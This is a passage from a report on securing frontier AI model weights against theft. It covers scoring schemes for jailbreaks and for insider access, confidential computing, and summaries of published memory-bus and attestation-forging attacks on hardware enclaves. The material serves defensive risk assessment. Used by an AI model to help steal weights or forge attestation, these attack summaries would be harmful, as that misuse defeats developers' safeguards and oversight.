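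Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI) scored every attack under each of the four methods. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the three scores for each factor, rounded the result and reviewed the reasoning themselves. For factors with numerical values, they measured how much the scores varied across attacks with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For factors with named values, as in CVSS, they used entropy, which is zero when every attack gets the same value and rises as the values become more evenly mixed.

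The scores varied very little from one attack to another. Factors with rigid, predefined values, such as those in CVSS, were particularly poor at separating the attacks, while more general factors did better. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that language models need their own metrics.

The result is plausible, since most of these attacks reach a model in much the same way, but the method may have exaggerated it. Averaging three scores and rounding them pulls unusual scores towards the middle. The researchers also tested their AI scorers on a few known vulnerabilities, and one result suggests that the scorers can misjudge the privileges an attack requires. For CVE-2019-9042, NVD's analysts rated the privileges required as High and the AI scorers rated them as None. The two vectors are otherwise identical, so this difference alone raises the score from 7.2 to 9.8. Mansour Bahar and Wazan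 attribute such differences mainly to changes in technology since the original assessments, but that doesn't explain why an attack would stop needing an administrator's account.

None of the seven types involves a person copying weights they can already access, so the study is only indirect evidence about insiders. Its entropy test is still useful, though. Within a group of administrators, the CVSS value for Privileges Required is always High, so its entropy is zero and it can't distinguish between them. An extension should record who employs the administrators, how many there are and what they can read, because these do vary.

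Anthropic took the other route and proposed a new scale for one kind of attack. In June 2026, after a dispute with the US government over a reported jailbreak of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic said it was developing a shared standard for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The early draft of Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things:

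- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily attackers can find out about it

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but may not lower it. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, assessors stop and score it zero. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

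CVSS measures the permissions an attacker gains, whereas Anthropic measures jailbreaks by what the attacker can newly do. An engineer who copies a weights file he is allowed to read gains no permissions. But before the theft he could run the model only on machines his employer controlled, and afterwards he can run it anywhere, without safeguards, or give it to someone else. By Anthropic's measure, that is a large gain. It would shrink if an equally capable model became free to download, so any score based on it would need a date.

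Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) warns that a scale has less credibility when the companies it applies to own and maintain it. This problem would be worse for a weight-theft score if Anthropic wrote it with the same partners as the jailbreak scale. Those partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also host Claude, so they would help decide how much their own staff add to the score. The article favors a neutral body such as OWASP to run the jailbreak scale, though its author discloses that he is a founding member of AIVSS.

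### A four-field access record

The record below is an illustration, not a published standard. An assessor keeps the CVSS vector unchanged and adds four fields for each class of people in the access register.

| Field | Possible values |
|---|---|
| HOLD: who holds the access | DEV (developer), HOST (host operator), CUST (customer), OUT (outsider) |
| NUM: how many of them can act alone | A number, ANY or UNKNOWN |
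| REACH: what they can get | ENCRYPTED (files without the keys), MEMORY (weights readable in a running machine), FILE (a readable file) |
| DET: whether the developer would detect a copy | BEFORE (before the weights leave), AFTER (only later), NO, UNKNOWN |

Suppose a flaw lets a cloud provider's operators read a guest's memory, and the provider has 150 of them, as in the invented register. The record is:

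`CVSS:3.1/AV:L/AC:L/PR:H/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:N/A:N`
`WEIGHTS:1.0/HOLD:HOST/NUM:150/REACH:MEMORY/DET:NO`

The first line still gives 6.0. The second adds that 150 people at another company could each use the flaw, and that the developer would not notice. For the 20 engineers who may read the decrypted weights, there is no first line because they need no flaw:

`WEIGHTS:1.0/HOLD:DEV/NUM:20/REACH:FILE/DET:AFTER`

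Strictly, only the first of these records is a CVSS extension, since FIRST's format assumes there is a vector to extend. The second has no vector, so it has to stand alone. This departs slightly from the rules, but it puts the engineers and the flaws on the same list.

HOLD records the employer, so the assessor does not have to decide whether a technician is an "insider". NUM counts only people who could take the weights alone. If every export needs a second person's approval, NUM falls to zero for that route, although two people could still work together to take the weights. Outsiders attacking over the internet get ANY, because nobody can count them and the CVSS score already describes their position well.

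REACH describes what someone can get by using a given access or flaw. A technician who can remove an encrypted drive from a server is rated ENCRYPTED, or FILE if he can also use the decryption key. MEMORY takes more effort than FILE, because someone reading a running machine's memory has to find the weights and piece them together, while someone with a file only has to copy it.

DET is the easiest field to score too generously. A monitor set to flag two-terabyte transfers could miss a thief who compresses the weights to a quarter of that size or sends them out over several weeks. The best evidence is a test in which someone with the relevant access tries to remove a dummy file of about the size a thief would take. AFTER is much worse than BEFORE, because a developer that discovers the theft after the weights have left cannot recall the copy. AFTER is still better than NO, because people who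 expect to be identified are less likely to steal.

The record omits willingness, which an assessor can't observe. It also omits seniority, vetting and debts, all of which probably matter. Adding fields for them would make the record harder to fill in, and a host operator that won't disclose how many technicians it employs is unlikely to disclose their debts.

### Why the number of people matters

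Suppose each person with access has the same chance *p* of stealing the weights in a given year, and each decides independently. The chance that one person does not steal them is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of *n* people does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.001 per cent, or 1 in 100,000 (an invented figure), the chance of a theft is about 0.075 per cent a year with 75 people and 2.5 per cent with 2,500. Over ten years, the chances are about 0.75 per cent and 22 per cent. The head counts are the midpoints of the ranges in Habryka's dispute with Karnofsky over who counts as a sophisticated insider.

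The comparison doesn't depend much on *p* as long as *p* is small. The chance of a theft is then roughly *n* times *p*, so 33 times as many people means about 33 times the risk. The ratio shrinks when *p* is larger, because the chance of a theft cannot exceed 100 per cent. If *p* is 1 in 500, the chance is about 14 per cent for 75 people and 99 per cent for 2,500, a ratio of about 7.

People also differ in how likely they are to steal weights, but this has little effect on a group's total risk if the average stays the same. When the individual chances are small, the total is close to their sum. A group of 2,500 people who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance is about as risky as a group with one person who has a 2.5 per cent chance and 2,499 who would never steal anything. Head counts are misleading when groups have different averages. A technician who would have to extract weights from a running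 machine is less likely to succeed than an engineer who can copy a file, so 900 technicians do not carry 45 times the risk of 20 engineers. The record therefore keeps each class separate.

The assumption of independence causes more trouble. If an executive at a cloud provider orders a team to take the weights, the staff are no longer making separate decisions. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of such an order each year (also invented), and that it always succeeds. The total chance of theft becomes:

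1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1 in 100,000 again, this gives about 1.1 per cent for 75 people and 3.4 per cent for 2,500. The larger group is only about three times as risky because the executive needs only a few people to obey. Cutting the number of technicians therefore does a lot to prevent theft by individuals but almost nothing to prevent theft ordered by an executive. The executive should have a separate record, with NUM set to 1 if he can direct staff to act without the agreement of anyone outside his control.

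Requiring two people for each export has the same limitation. Among 20 engineers there are 190 possible pairs. If two people's decisions were independent, the chance that both members of some pair would choose to steal in the same year would be about 2 in 100 million, compared with 2 in 10,000 for 20 engineers who can each act alone. But thieves who work together have usually talked about it first, and a briber can recruit both. The requirement probably still reduces the risk a lot, but by far less than a factor of 10,000.

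### One number or four fields

A security team with 300 findings has to decide which to fix first. If the standard provides only four-field records and no score, people will rank the findings by instinct or invent a score that nobody else can check. Anthropic wants a shared jailbreak scale partly so that developers can sort new findings and describe the level of risk consistently to governments, and the same reasons apply to scoring risks to model weights.

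Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, go furthest in arguing for a single score. They argue that existing frameworks make organisations aware of risks without helping them set priorities. They sorted more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities and designed a five-layer calculation that combines likelihood, impact, regulation, technical exposure and deployment conditions into one score. The last layer simulates how the score would change as conditions vary.

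Simulation can't make up for missing data. If *p* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1 per cent, the yearly chance of theft for 2,500 people ranges from 0.25 to 92 per cent. A composite score calculated from the middle of that range would look precise but be almost uninformative.

Adding up points for each field avoids guessing *p*, but it treats the gaps between ordinal values as if they had been measured. OWASP includes a caveat in AIVSS about the difference between ordinal and interval scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing positions in a race. On an interval scale, equal gaps mean equal differences, as with degrees of temperature. REACH is ordinal, because a readable file is worse than readable memory but nobody has measured by how much.

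Changing the points assigned to each value can reverse a ranking, even if the values stay in the same order. Suppose an assessor gives 2 points for 11 to 100 people and 4 points for more than 1,000, and gives ENCRYPTED, MEMORY and FILE 1, 2 and 3 points. A class of 2,500 people who can read memory scores 6, and a class of 20 engineers with a readable file scores 5. Another assessor, who thinks a readable file is much worse, gives FILE 5 points. The engineers now score 7 and rank first, though neither assessor has made a mistake.

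Experts could rank the combinations instead, as they did for CVSS 4.0. FIRST turned their comparisons into an order with Elo, the method used to rank chess players from their game results. If assessors sorted head counts into five bands and left out the unknown values, the four fields would have 180 combinations, fewer than the 270 sets that FIRST's experts compared. The ranking would be based on many people's judgement instead of one assessor's choice of points.

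Even so, the ranking would be only as good as the experts' knowledge, and they have seen very few weight thefts. Some choices would also remain arbitrary. For example, FIRST set the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical by averaging the opinions of five members of a group of more than 30.

A single score also doesn't show which fix is needed. A high score caused by 2,500 cloud technicians calls for hardware isolation or a different host, while the same score caused by 20 engineers who can read the weight files calls for changes to how those engineers work. If a regulator sets a maximum score, a developer can meet it by improving whichever field is easiest to improve. Unknown values are especially hard to score. If they count as the worst case, a developer that admits what it does not know may score worse than one that guesses. If they count as average, a host operator with a very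 large staff benefits from refusing to answer.

The history of CVSS suggests that warnings do not prevent this kind of misuse. FIRST has said for years that the base score does not measure risk, yet Resilient Cyber reports that the US government long relied mainly on that score to set deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities. CISA has since replaced those rules with SSVC, in which the analyst answers a series of questions about the vulnerability to decide how urgently to act.

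Such decision rules suit the four fields better than a sum. A developer might decide that if anyone can act alone on a readable file and DET is NO, it will fix the problem before putting a more capable model on that system. If HOLD is HOST and either NUM or DET is UNKNOWN, it might require an answer from the provider before renewing the contract. People can argue with these rules without first working out what a score of 6.3 means. A developer that wants a single number for its own queue can calculate one, but it should publish the records and the points it assigned with it, so that readers who would give a readable file different points can redo the ranking.

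## How far hardware isolation keeps the host operator out

A cloud provider's operator who can read a guest's memory is recorded as MEMORY in the four-field access record. Confidential computing could lower that to ENCRYPTED, because its designers assume that whoever runs the machine is an attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume this attacker has complete control of the host, its network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Under this assumption, a dishonest operator and a hacker using the operator's account pose the same threat.

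The two companies take their general threat model from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The consortium aims to make an attack by the machine's owner or operator no longer "economically or logically viable", which is a weaker goal than making it impossible. An attack that is too expensive to be worth using on a customer record may still be worth the money to someone who wants a frontier model.

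### From encrypted weights to a running model

The protected part of the machine is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. It can be one program or a whole virtual machine. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, readable weights exist only inside it:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the files in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key management service holds the key.
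2. The host operator's software starts the enclave and passes it the encrypted weights. The hardware stops the host's operating system and debugging tools from reading the enclave's memory.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the enclave's code and signs it. This signed attestation document also contains a public key that the enclave has just created.
4. The key service checks the signature and the fingerprint. If the code is the version that the developer approved, the service encrypts the weights' key so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it back.
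5. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The operator's machines carry every message between the enclave and the key service, but the operator sees only encrypted data. The operator can still copy the encrypted weights and keep them until someone breaks into the key service or finds a weakness in the encryption. ENCRYPTED is therefore a much better value than MEMORY, but it still means the operator has some access.

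The protection also has to extend to the graphics processors (GPUs). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this protection for Blackwell GPUs paired with Intel processors that use TDX, Intel's technology for isolating virtual machines. The hardware encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs. A verifier checks signed reports from the processor and the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only if the reports are valid.

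Some configurations protect less. NVIDIA's release notes describe a mode for the Blackwell B200 that allows only one GPU per confidential virtual machine, but the largest models need many. Another mode, Protected PCIe, leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic, though equipment that can read NVIDIA's proprietary link may be hard to obtain. An assessor should ask which chips and which mode a host uses for confidential computing.

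Even on Blackwell, the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding models from thieves who get into GPU memory, encrypting that memory would slow down every access too much. The hardware does control which programs may read the memory, but a flaw in those controls could expose readable weights.

### Whom the developer still has to trust

With confidential computing, the developer no longer has to trust the host's administrator, but still has to trust the chip maker, the holder of the keys and whoever wrote the enclave's code.

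The chip maker's hardware signs the attestation document, so anyone who steals the signing keys can forge one. Outsiders also have limited ways to check the design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that only one component of NVIDIA's system, the GPU kernel module, was open source. The paper gives test results where testing was possible and speculates about some of the rest.

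Who holds the keys matters more for hosting, because it may be the cloud provider. A provider's own key service is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider could bypass the service's rules and decrypt the weights. A hacker who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account could also decrypt them by editing the access policy. The developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machine elsewhere, but must then build the service securely and check attestation documents correctly. It can also run the service inside the enclave, so the key never leaves. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, but it is difficult on some current enclaves because they have no permanent storage for keys.

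If the provider keeps the keys, an assessor should not lower the risk rating for its staff as a whole. The operators of the virtualisation layer may have lost access, but anyone who can override the key service and copy the encrypted files can still get the weights.

Whoever writes the enclave's code could make it decrypt the weights and send them out, so both companies need to read the source code. They also need to check that the running program matches it. They can do this with a reproducible build, in which each side compiles the code separately and compares the results. If only the host operator compiles the program, the developer can't rule out an added function that leaks the weights. If the developer retires an enclave because of a security flaw but forgets to withdraw its permission to request keys, an attacker can also start the old version and exploit the flaw.

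The developer's own staff may also keep their access. NVIDIA's documentation includes a deployment type for AI labs that run dedicated hosts, in which the lab's host software and administrators are trusted but the owner of the infrastructure is not. For models at the two highest security levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer may also want to isolate the weights from itself, beginning at the start of training.

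### Four attacks on protected memory

Between December 2024 and October 2025, academic researchers published four attacks on the memory that enclaves use. The table gives the approximate equipment costs.

| Attack | Equipment | Products affected | Vendor's response | Published CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Under $10 | AMD SEV-SNP on third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors | Firmware update | 5.3 (version 3.1) |
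| Battering RAM | $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | AMD planned no fix; Intel recommended an extra protection on newer processors | None |
| WireTap | $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Intel called it out of scope | None |
| TEE.fail | $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA confidential computing, on systems with DDR5 memory | Intel and AMD called it out of scope | None |

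The BadRAM, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks all cost too little to deter a thief who wanted a frontier model. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* and The Hacker News (2025) give the costs of BadRAM and Battering RAM. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* gives the cost of WireTap, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives the cost of TEE.fail.

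Access is the harder requirement, because Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all need someone to fit a device to the server's memory. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Getting kernel control would be a serious obstacle for a burglar but not for a host operator, whose staff have it as part of their jobs. Some manufacturers leave their memory modules unlocked, which SecurityWeek reports could allow a BadRAM attack by software alone.

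The attacks also threaten attestation. The BadRAM researchers said they could fake attestation reports and put a backdoor into any virtual machine protected by AMD's technology. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the WireTap researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. The TEE.fail team used stolen keys to run GPU workloads outside the protected environment while passing NVIDIA's attestation. A key service that accepts a forged report will release the key to the weights, which lets the thief decrypt them.

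### What the vendors score and what they exclude

AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates BadRAM High for loss of integrity and None for loss of confidentiality. The None rating seems hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that they could reach encrypted memory and insert backdoors. If an analyst also rates the confidentiality loss High, the score rises from 5.3 to 7.2, the same as for AMD's microcode flaw. Under AMD's rating, a High Confidentiality Requirement multiplies a confidentiality value of zero, so the score stays at 5.3 however valuable the model is.

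AMD published its bulletin on BadRAM in December 2024, but MITRE's *CVE-2024-21944* (2026), the official catalogue entry, did not appear until June 2026.

The other three attacks have no published score. Intel said it did not plan to issue a CVE identifier for WireTap or Battering RAM because its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against tampering. Intel had stated this limit in 2021, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the same position. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) responds to Battering RAM and says the attack falls outside the published threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not fixing TEE.fail.

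An assessor who relies on public scores will therefore find BadRAM, which AMD has patched, but miss three attacks that the vendors have mostly left unpatched. The assessor can score those three by hand. If they follow AMD's choices for BadRAM but change the attack vector to Physical and record a High loss of confidentiality as the only impact, the CVSS 3.1 score is 4.7, or 6.8 with a High Confidentiality Requirement. Both scores are Medium, largely because of the Physical attack vector.

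The vendors' position is a reasonable description of their products, since they published the limits before these attacks appeared. Those limits are easy to overlook once other companies build services on the chips. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a reposted news article, criticises the "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" of companies that use the technology. RAND wants enclaves at its two highest security levels to include protection against physical attacks. A processor whose maker excludes such attacks can't meet that requirement alone, so the building's physical security has to provide the missing protection.

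*TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that it is unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix for Battering RAM and TEE.fail. It traces both attacks to the way current processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address is encrypted in the same way every time, so repeated values are recognisable. A fix would require a redesigned encryption engine. Intel once sold a consumer version of SGX that varied the encryption with each write, but discontinued it partly because of its performance. The extra protection that Intel recommended against Battering RAM is available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, but TEE.fail affects both generations.

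### Attacks that need no physical access

Some attacks on hardware isolation need no physical access to the server, so an assessor can't simply move the remote operators to ENCRYPTED and concentrate on the technicians. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, known as Milan. The processor derives the key that signs its attestation reports from this secret, so a thief who has it could probably forge a report showing fully updated firmware. On a Milan host, a good attestation report is therefore weak evidence of protection against an operator with the skill to carry out the attack.

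AMD also excludes some software attacks from its threat model. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to a tool that lets the host trace which parts of memory a protected virtual machine uses, and AMD's *SNPeek* covers a similar toolkit. AMD considers both known behaviour and out of scope. These side channels probably pose little danger to the weights, because a model reads most of its weights in an order that doesn't depend on their values. They are more worrying for the code that handles the decryption key. AMD advises programmers to write such code so that its timing doesn't depend on the key.

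### Guards, cages and cameras

Physical security would have to prevent even a brief visit to the data centre to stop TEE.fail. The attack takes 15 minutes according to the forum post that gives its cost, and three according to Schneier on Security. Vendors can reply that data centres already have physical security. The forum post lists what a Google data centre has: armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance, six layers of access control and the destruction of old storage media. Its author accepts that a random attacker can't walk in and attach a device to the memory.

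Guards let the provider's own technicians in, so the provider needs other measures against them, such as cages that only two people together can open, cameras pointed at the open racks, and seals that show whether someone has opened a server. These probably reduce the risk a great deal. A technician normally has to switch a server off to fit something under a memory module, so he would have to explain an unplanned shutdown as well as avoid the cameras. The measures work less well against Habryka's scenario of a team acting on a senior executive's orders, because the executive may also control the cameras. A developer that takes this possibility seriously would want its own staff, or an independent company, to hold the footage and inspect the seals.

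Attestation shows that a chip is genuine, but it doesn't normally show where the chip is. A thief could buy a server with the same kind of processor, extract its attestation key at home, where no guard would stop him, and use that key to impersonate a protected machine. If the developer's key service accepts any genuine chip running the approved code, it might send him the key that decrypts the weights. He would still need the encrypted weights, which an accomplice at the cloud provider could copy. The key service should therefore accept only machines that the developer has specifically approved.

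### What a developer can check from outside

A developer can check the hardware and the code it runs without visiting the data centre. NVIDIA's GPU attestation shows that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic firmware. The processor's report gives a fingerprint of the code inside the enclave, which the developer can confirm by compiling the code. On AMD systems, the report also shows whether the host has applied the BadRAM fix. The developer can also log every request for the weights' key, and should investigate any that matches no planned restart. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights.

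Newer proposals would also show who controls the machine. Intel says platform owners can prove which machines are theirs by identifying the certificates they hold. *Mind the Gap*, a post on the Flashbots forum, describes a protocol that combines a signature from the chip maker with one from the data-centre operator, and *TEE Anchor* also relies on an organisation to vouch for its machines. These methods would expose a thief with a server at home. They would help much less against a data-centre operator, because the developer would be relying on that operator to vouch for its own machines.

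Attestation reports do not record who has entered the server room and cannot reliably detect a device on the memory bus, so the developer also needs inspections, contract terms and independent audits. Amazon's Nitro System is a partial example. Amazon designed it to give its own operators no access to customers' machines and wrote this guarantee into its service terms, and the security company NCC Group reviewed the claim in 2023. Such a review supports the rating for remote operators as of its date, but provides little evidence about later changes to the staff or the building.

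A published design is weaker evidence than any of these. Anthropic named the security of model weights as one of two main reasons for adopting confidential inference, but said it was still researching and building the technology. An assessor therefore can't infer from the white paper that it protects Claude's weights in any particular data centre.

### Changing the access record

The hypothetical risk register for a cloud-hosted copy of the weights shows how the ratings might change, assuming that the developer holds the keys, both companies have checked the code, and the processors have no known flaw that an operator could exploit through software.

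| People with access | REACH without isolation | REACH with isolation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 engineers authorised to read the weights | FILE | FILE, unless the developer removes their direct access |
| 150 operators of the virtualisation layer | MEMORY | ENCRYPTED |
| 900 technicians, if they can also control the host's software | MEMORY | FILE, through a forged attestation report |
| An executive who can direct operators and technicians | MEMORY | FILE, by the same method |

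The technicians' value looks worse after isolation because a forged report can release the key to the whole model. The attack is still harder than reading unprotected memory, so an assessor should record the effort alongside the value. The number of people (NUM) falls to zero for technicians if the provider gives none of them control of the host's software, because each would need an operator's help. The provider would have to show that its technicians cannot get that control themselves, for instance by restarting the server from their own drive.

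Every downgrade needs a processor model, a firmware version and a date. If the host in this example turned out to use Milan processors, an attestation report would no longer be enough to keep the 150 operators at ENCRYPTED.

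## Comparing cloud and on-premise hosting

Hardware isolation can keep a cloud provider's operators away from the weights. A developer can also avoid those operators by running the model in its own building or giving a copy to the customer, but then other people run the machine. The table gives the four-field record for one copy of the weights under each arrangement, and every row describes the host's own administrators. D marks an entry that follows from published descriptions of the arrangement or the technology. J marks a judgement, which anyone with access to a real site should replace with evidence.

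| Arrangement | Isolation | HOLD | NUM | REACH | DET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-owned | No | DEV (D) | UNKNOWN | FILE (J) | AFTER (J) |
| Developer-owned | Yes | DEV (D) | UNKNOWN | ENCRYPTED (J) | AFTER (J) |
| Cloud | No | HOST (D) | UNKNOWN | MEMORY (D) | NO (J) |
| Cloud | Yes | HOST (D) | UNKNOWN | ENCRYPTED (J) | AFTER (J) |
| Customer on-premise | No | CUST (D) | UNKNOWN | FILE (D) | NO (J) |
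| Customer on-premise | Yes | CUST (D) | UNKNOWN | FILE, by attacking the hardware (J) | AFTER if connected, NO if disconnected (J) |

HOLD follows from the definition of each arrangement. NUM is UNKNOWN throughout because there appears to be no public count for any real deployment.

At a developer's own site, an administrator can probably get a readable file, since one company holds both the machines and the keys. A careful developer could withhold the keys from its administrators, which would change the entry to MEMORY. Isolation lowers the entry to ENCRYPTED only if a separate team controls the keys and approves the enclave's code. DET is AFTER in both rows because the developer owns the logs and has a fair chance of tracing a copy later. A developer that has caught someone removing a dummy file in a test could claim BEFORE.

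Cloud operators are at MEMORY because they control the virtualisation layer. This layer runs beneath the developer's software, which keeps no record of what the operators do, so DET is NO. If the developer uses isolation and holds the encryption keys, the operators have access only to encrypted files. To decrypt the weights, they would normally have to request a key from the developer's key service, and the developer would have a log of the request. This improves DET only to AFTER, because the service may have released the key by the time anyone reads the log.

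A customer's administrators need the keys to run an ordinary model and also control the logs, so the entries are FILE and NO. Isolation takes the keys away from them, but the same few people often run the host's software and can open the case, which is all the access the TEE.fail attack on protected memory needs. FILE therefore remains the cautious entry, although theft becomes much harder. DET depends on whether the machine is connected to a network. A connected machine has to keep contacting the developer, so the developer can notice an unplanned restart. Disconnecting the machine blocks remote theft but also stops the developer from seeing what the customer does with it.

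### Who holds the keys in real deployments

Companies disclose more about their hardware than about who can get into it.

| Deployment | Who administers the machines | Who holds the keys to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | Providers run the hosts; further details are not public | Not public |
| Gemini on a customer's connected machine | Google manages the software, the customer maintains the hardware | Not public, presumably Google |
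| Gemini at an air-gapped site | Google, a partner or both | Not public |
| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | Not public, presumably the laboratory | Not public |

Anthropic's assurance that its ASL-3 protections cover its cloud deployments doesn't show who holds the keys or whether the weights run under hardware isolation. Amazon's promise to keep its own operators out isn't evidence of what Google or Microsoft does. For an outside assessor, the cautious entry for all three providers is MEMORY.

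Google is involved in all three arrangements. It runs Gemini in its own data centres, hosts Claude for Anthropic, and lets customers run some Gemini models in their own buildings through Google Distributed Cloud. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions of that product. The air-gapped version has no outside connection and uses hardware that Google supplies. In the connected version, Google manages software on the customer's own hardware.

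For the connected version, the customer buys a Dell server with eight NVIDIA graphics processors, built to Google's exact specification, and a Google technician visits to install the software. The customer is responsible for maintaining the machine, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines. Google Cloud says these shut down if their attestation link to Google fails for more than 30 continuous minutes, and stay down until it returns. Shorter interruptions don't trigger the shutdown, so Google would need to investigate unexplained ones separately.

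Customers have to give Google API keys for an Intel certification service, but these keys do not decrypt the weights. Google presumably controls the decryption keys, since giving them to the customer would defeat the purpose of the isolation. The specified server has a fifth-generation Intel Xeon processor and DDR5 memory, a combination that TEE.fail affects. Nobody appears to have published an attack on Google's machine, and Google may have added other protections. An assessor should also ask who controls the server's remote-management device, which is another way into the host.

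So far, the connected version offers limited evidence from real use. Google Cloud's *Order Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API* describes it as a preview for evaluation and testing only.

Cirrascale, an American company that hosts AI hardware, sells a similar machine for use in its own data centres or the customer's. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model exists only in volatile memory and disappears when the power goes off. He added that tampering shuts the machine down and leaves a marker, after which the machine has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Losing the model at power-off would hinder someone who steals a switched-off server, but it does less against someone who attacks the hardware in place, as in TEE.fail. VentureBeat concludes that even physical possession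 gives no access to the model, which is a stronger claim than Intel or AMD makes for its chips.

Parts of Driggers's account are hard to reconcile. He said that customers who can never connect to an outside network get a new model by having the whole server replaced with one that already holds it. But servers travel without power, so a model held only in volatile memory would be lost in transit. Either someone loads the weights on site or an encrypted copy travels on the drives, and the people who handle that copy belong in the register too. A fully disconnected machine also could not maintain the constant link that Google requires for its connected version. Cirrascale advertises both connected and air-gapped deployments, so Driggers may have been describing more than one product.

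At air-gapped sites, even HOLD can vary. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* says that Google, a trusted partner or both can operate the site, and that customers can specify the operators' citizenship and security clearances. If Google's staff run it, HOLD is DEV, even though the machine is in someone else's building. Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes one infrastructure group that sets up the hardware, installs patches and monitors the security alerts and logs. The people best placed to take the weights may therefore also be those watching for theft, unless the customer divides the work differently.

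The clearest case of weights leaving the developer for a government site is OpenAI's deployment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to deploy a reasoning model on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. By August 2025, the laboratory was running o3 there on a classified network, as a shared resource for the nuclear security laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). NNSA (2025), the US agency responsible for those laboratories, gives the same account. Researchers who only ask the model questions don't count towards NUM. There appears to be no public information on whether Microsoft's staff have any administrator rights or whether the weights run under hardware isolation.

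### The best case for each arrangement

A developer that owns its data centre can vet everyone who enters, watch what they do and dismiss them. It can also redesign the facility to protect the weights, for example by putting the most capable model on a network that few people can use. However, everyone works for the same company, so one chief executive may direct the people who hold the keys, the people who run the machines and the people who would investigate a theft. The developer can separate these teams, but it has to enforce the separation on its own staff and leadership. A company that has always rented its machines also has to learn how to run a secure building.

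Large cloud providers have been securing data centres for longer than most AI developers have existed. They employ specialists in firmware and virtualisation and can patch thousands of machines quickly. Some also run classified data centres for the US government, so they know how to guard against their own staff, although their ordinary data centres may not have the same controls. With isolation and developer-held keys, a cloud operator has access to the machine but not to the key. However, using a cloud provider means letting in another company's operators, often at many sites. If a provider serves the model from 20 regions, it probably needs a copy of the weights in each, and a thief can target the region with the weakest security.

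The strongest argument for a disconnected customer site is that a remote thief has no network connection to attack. Such a site may also have very few administrators. At a place like Los Alamos, the government vets them more thoroughly than a private developer could, and the laboratory has its own reasons to be strict. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that the model there has access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data. A bank with a similar disconnected machine on its premises has the same protection from remote attack, but not the government's vetting. In both cases, the developer has to rely on the customer to employ and monitor the administrators.

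Updates are also slower. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* tells customers to download the software elsewhere and carry it in on a portable drive. If AMD or Intel fixes a flaw in its isolation, the site remains exposed until someone brings in and installs the update. The models may be older too. Google's guide to the connected version lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, while Sambi said in April 2026 that the latest Flash models were available in preview on newer hardware. Using an older model does reduce the risk of theft, because fewer people will want to steal it.

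### Limits on outgoing traffic

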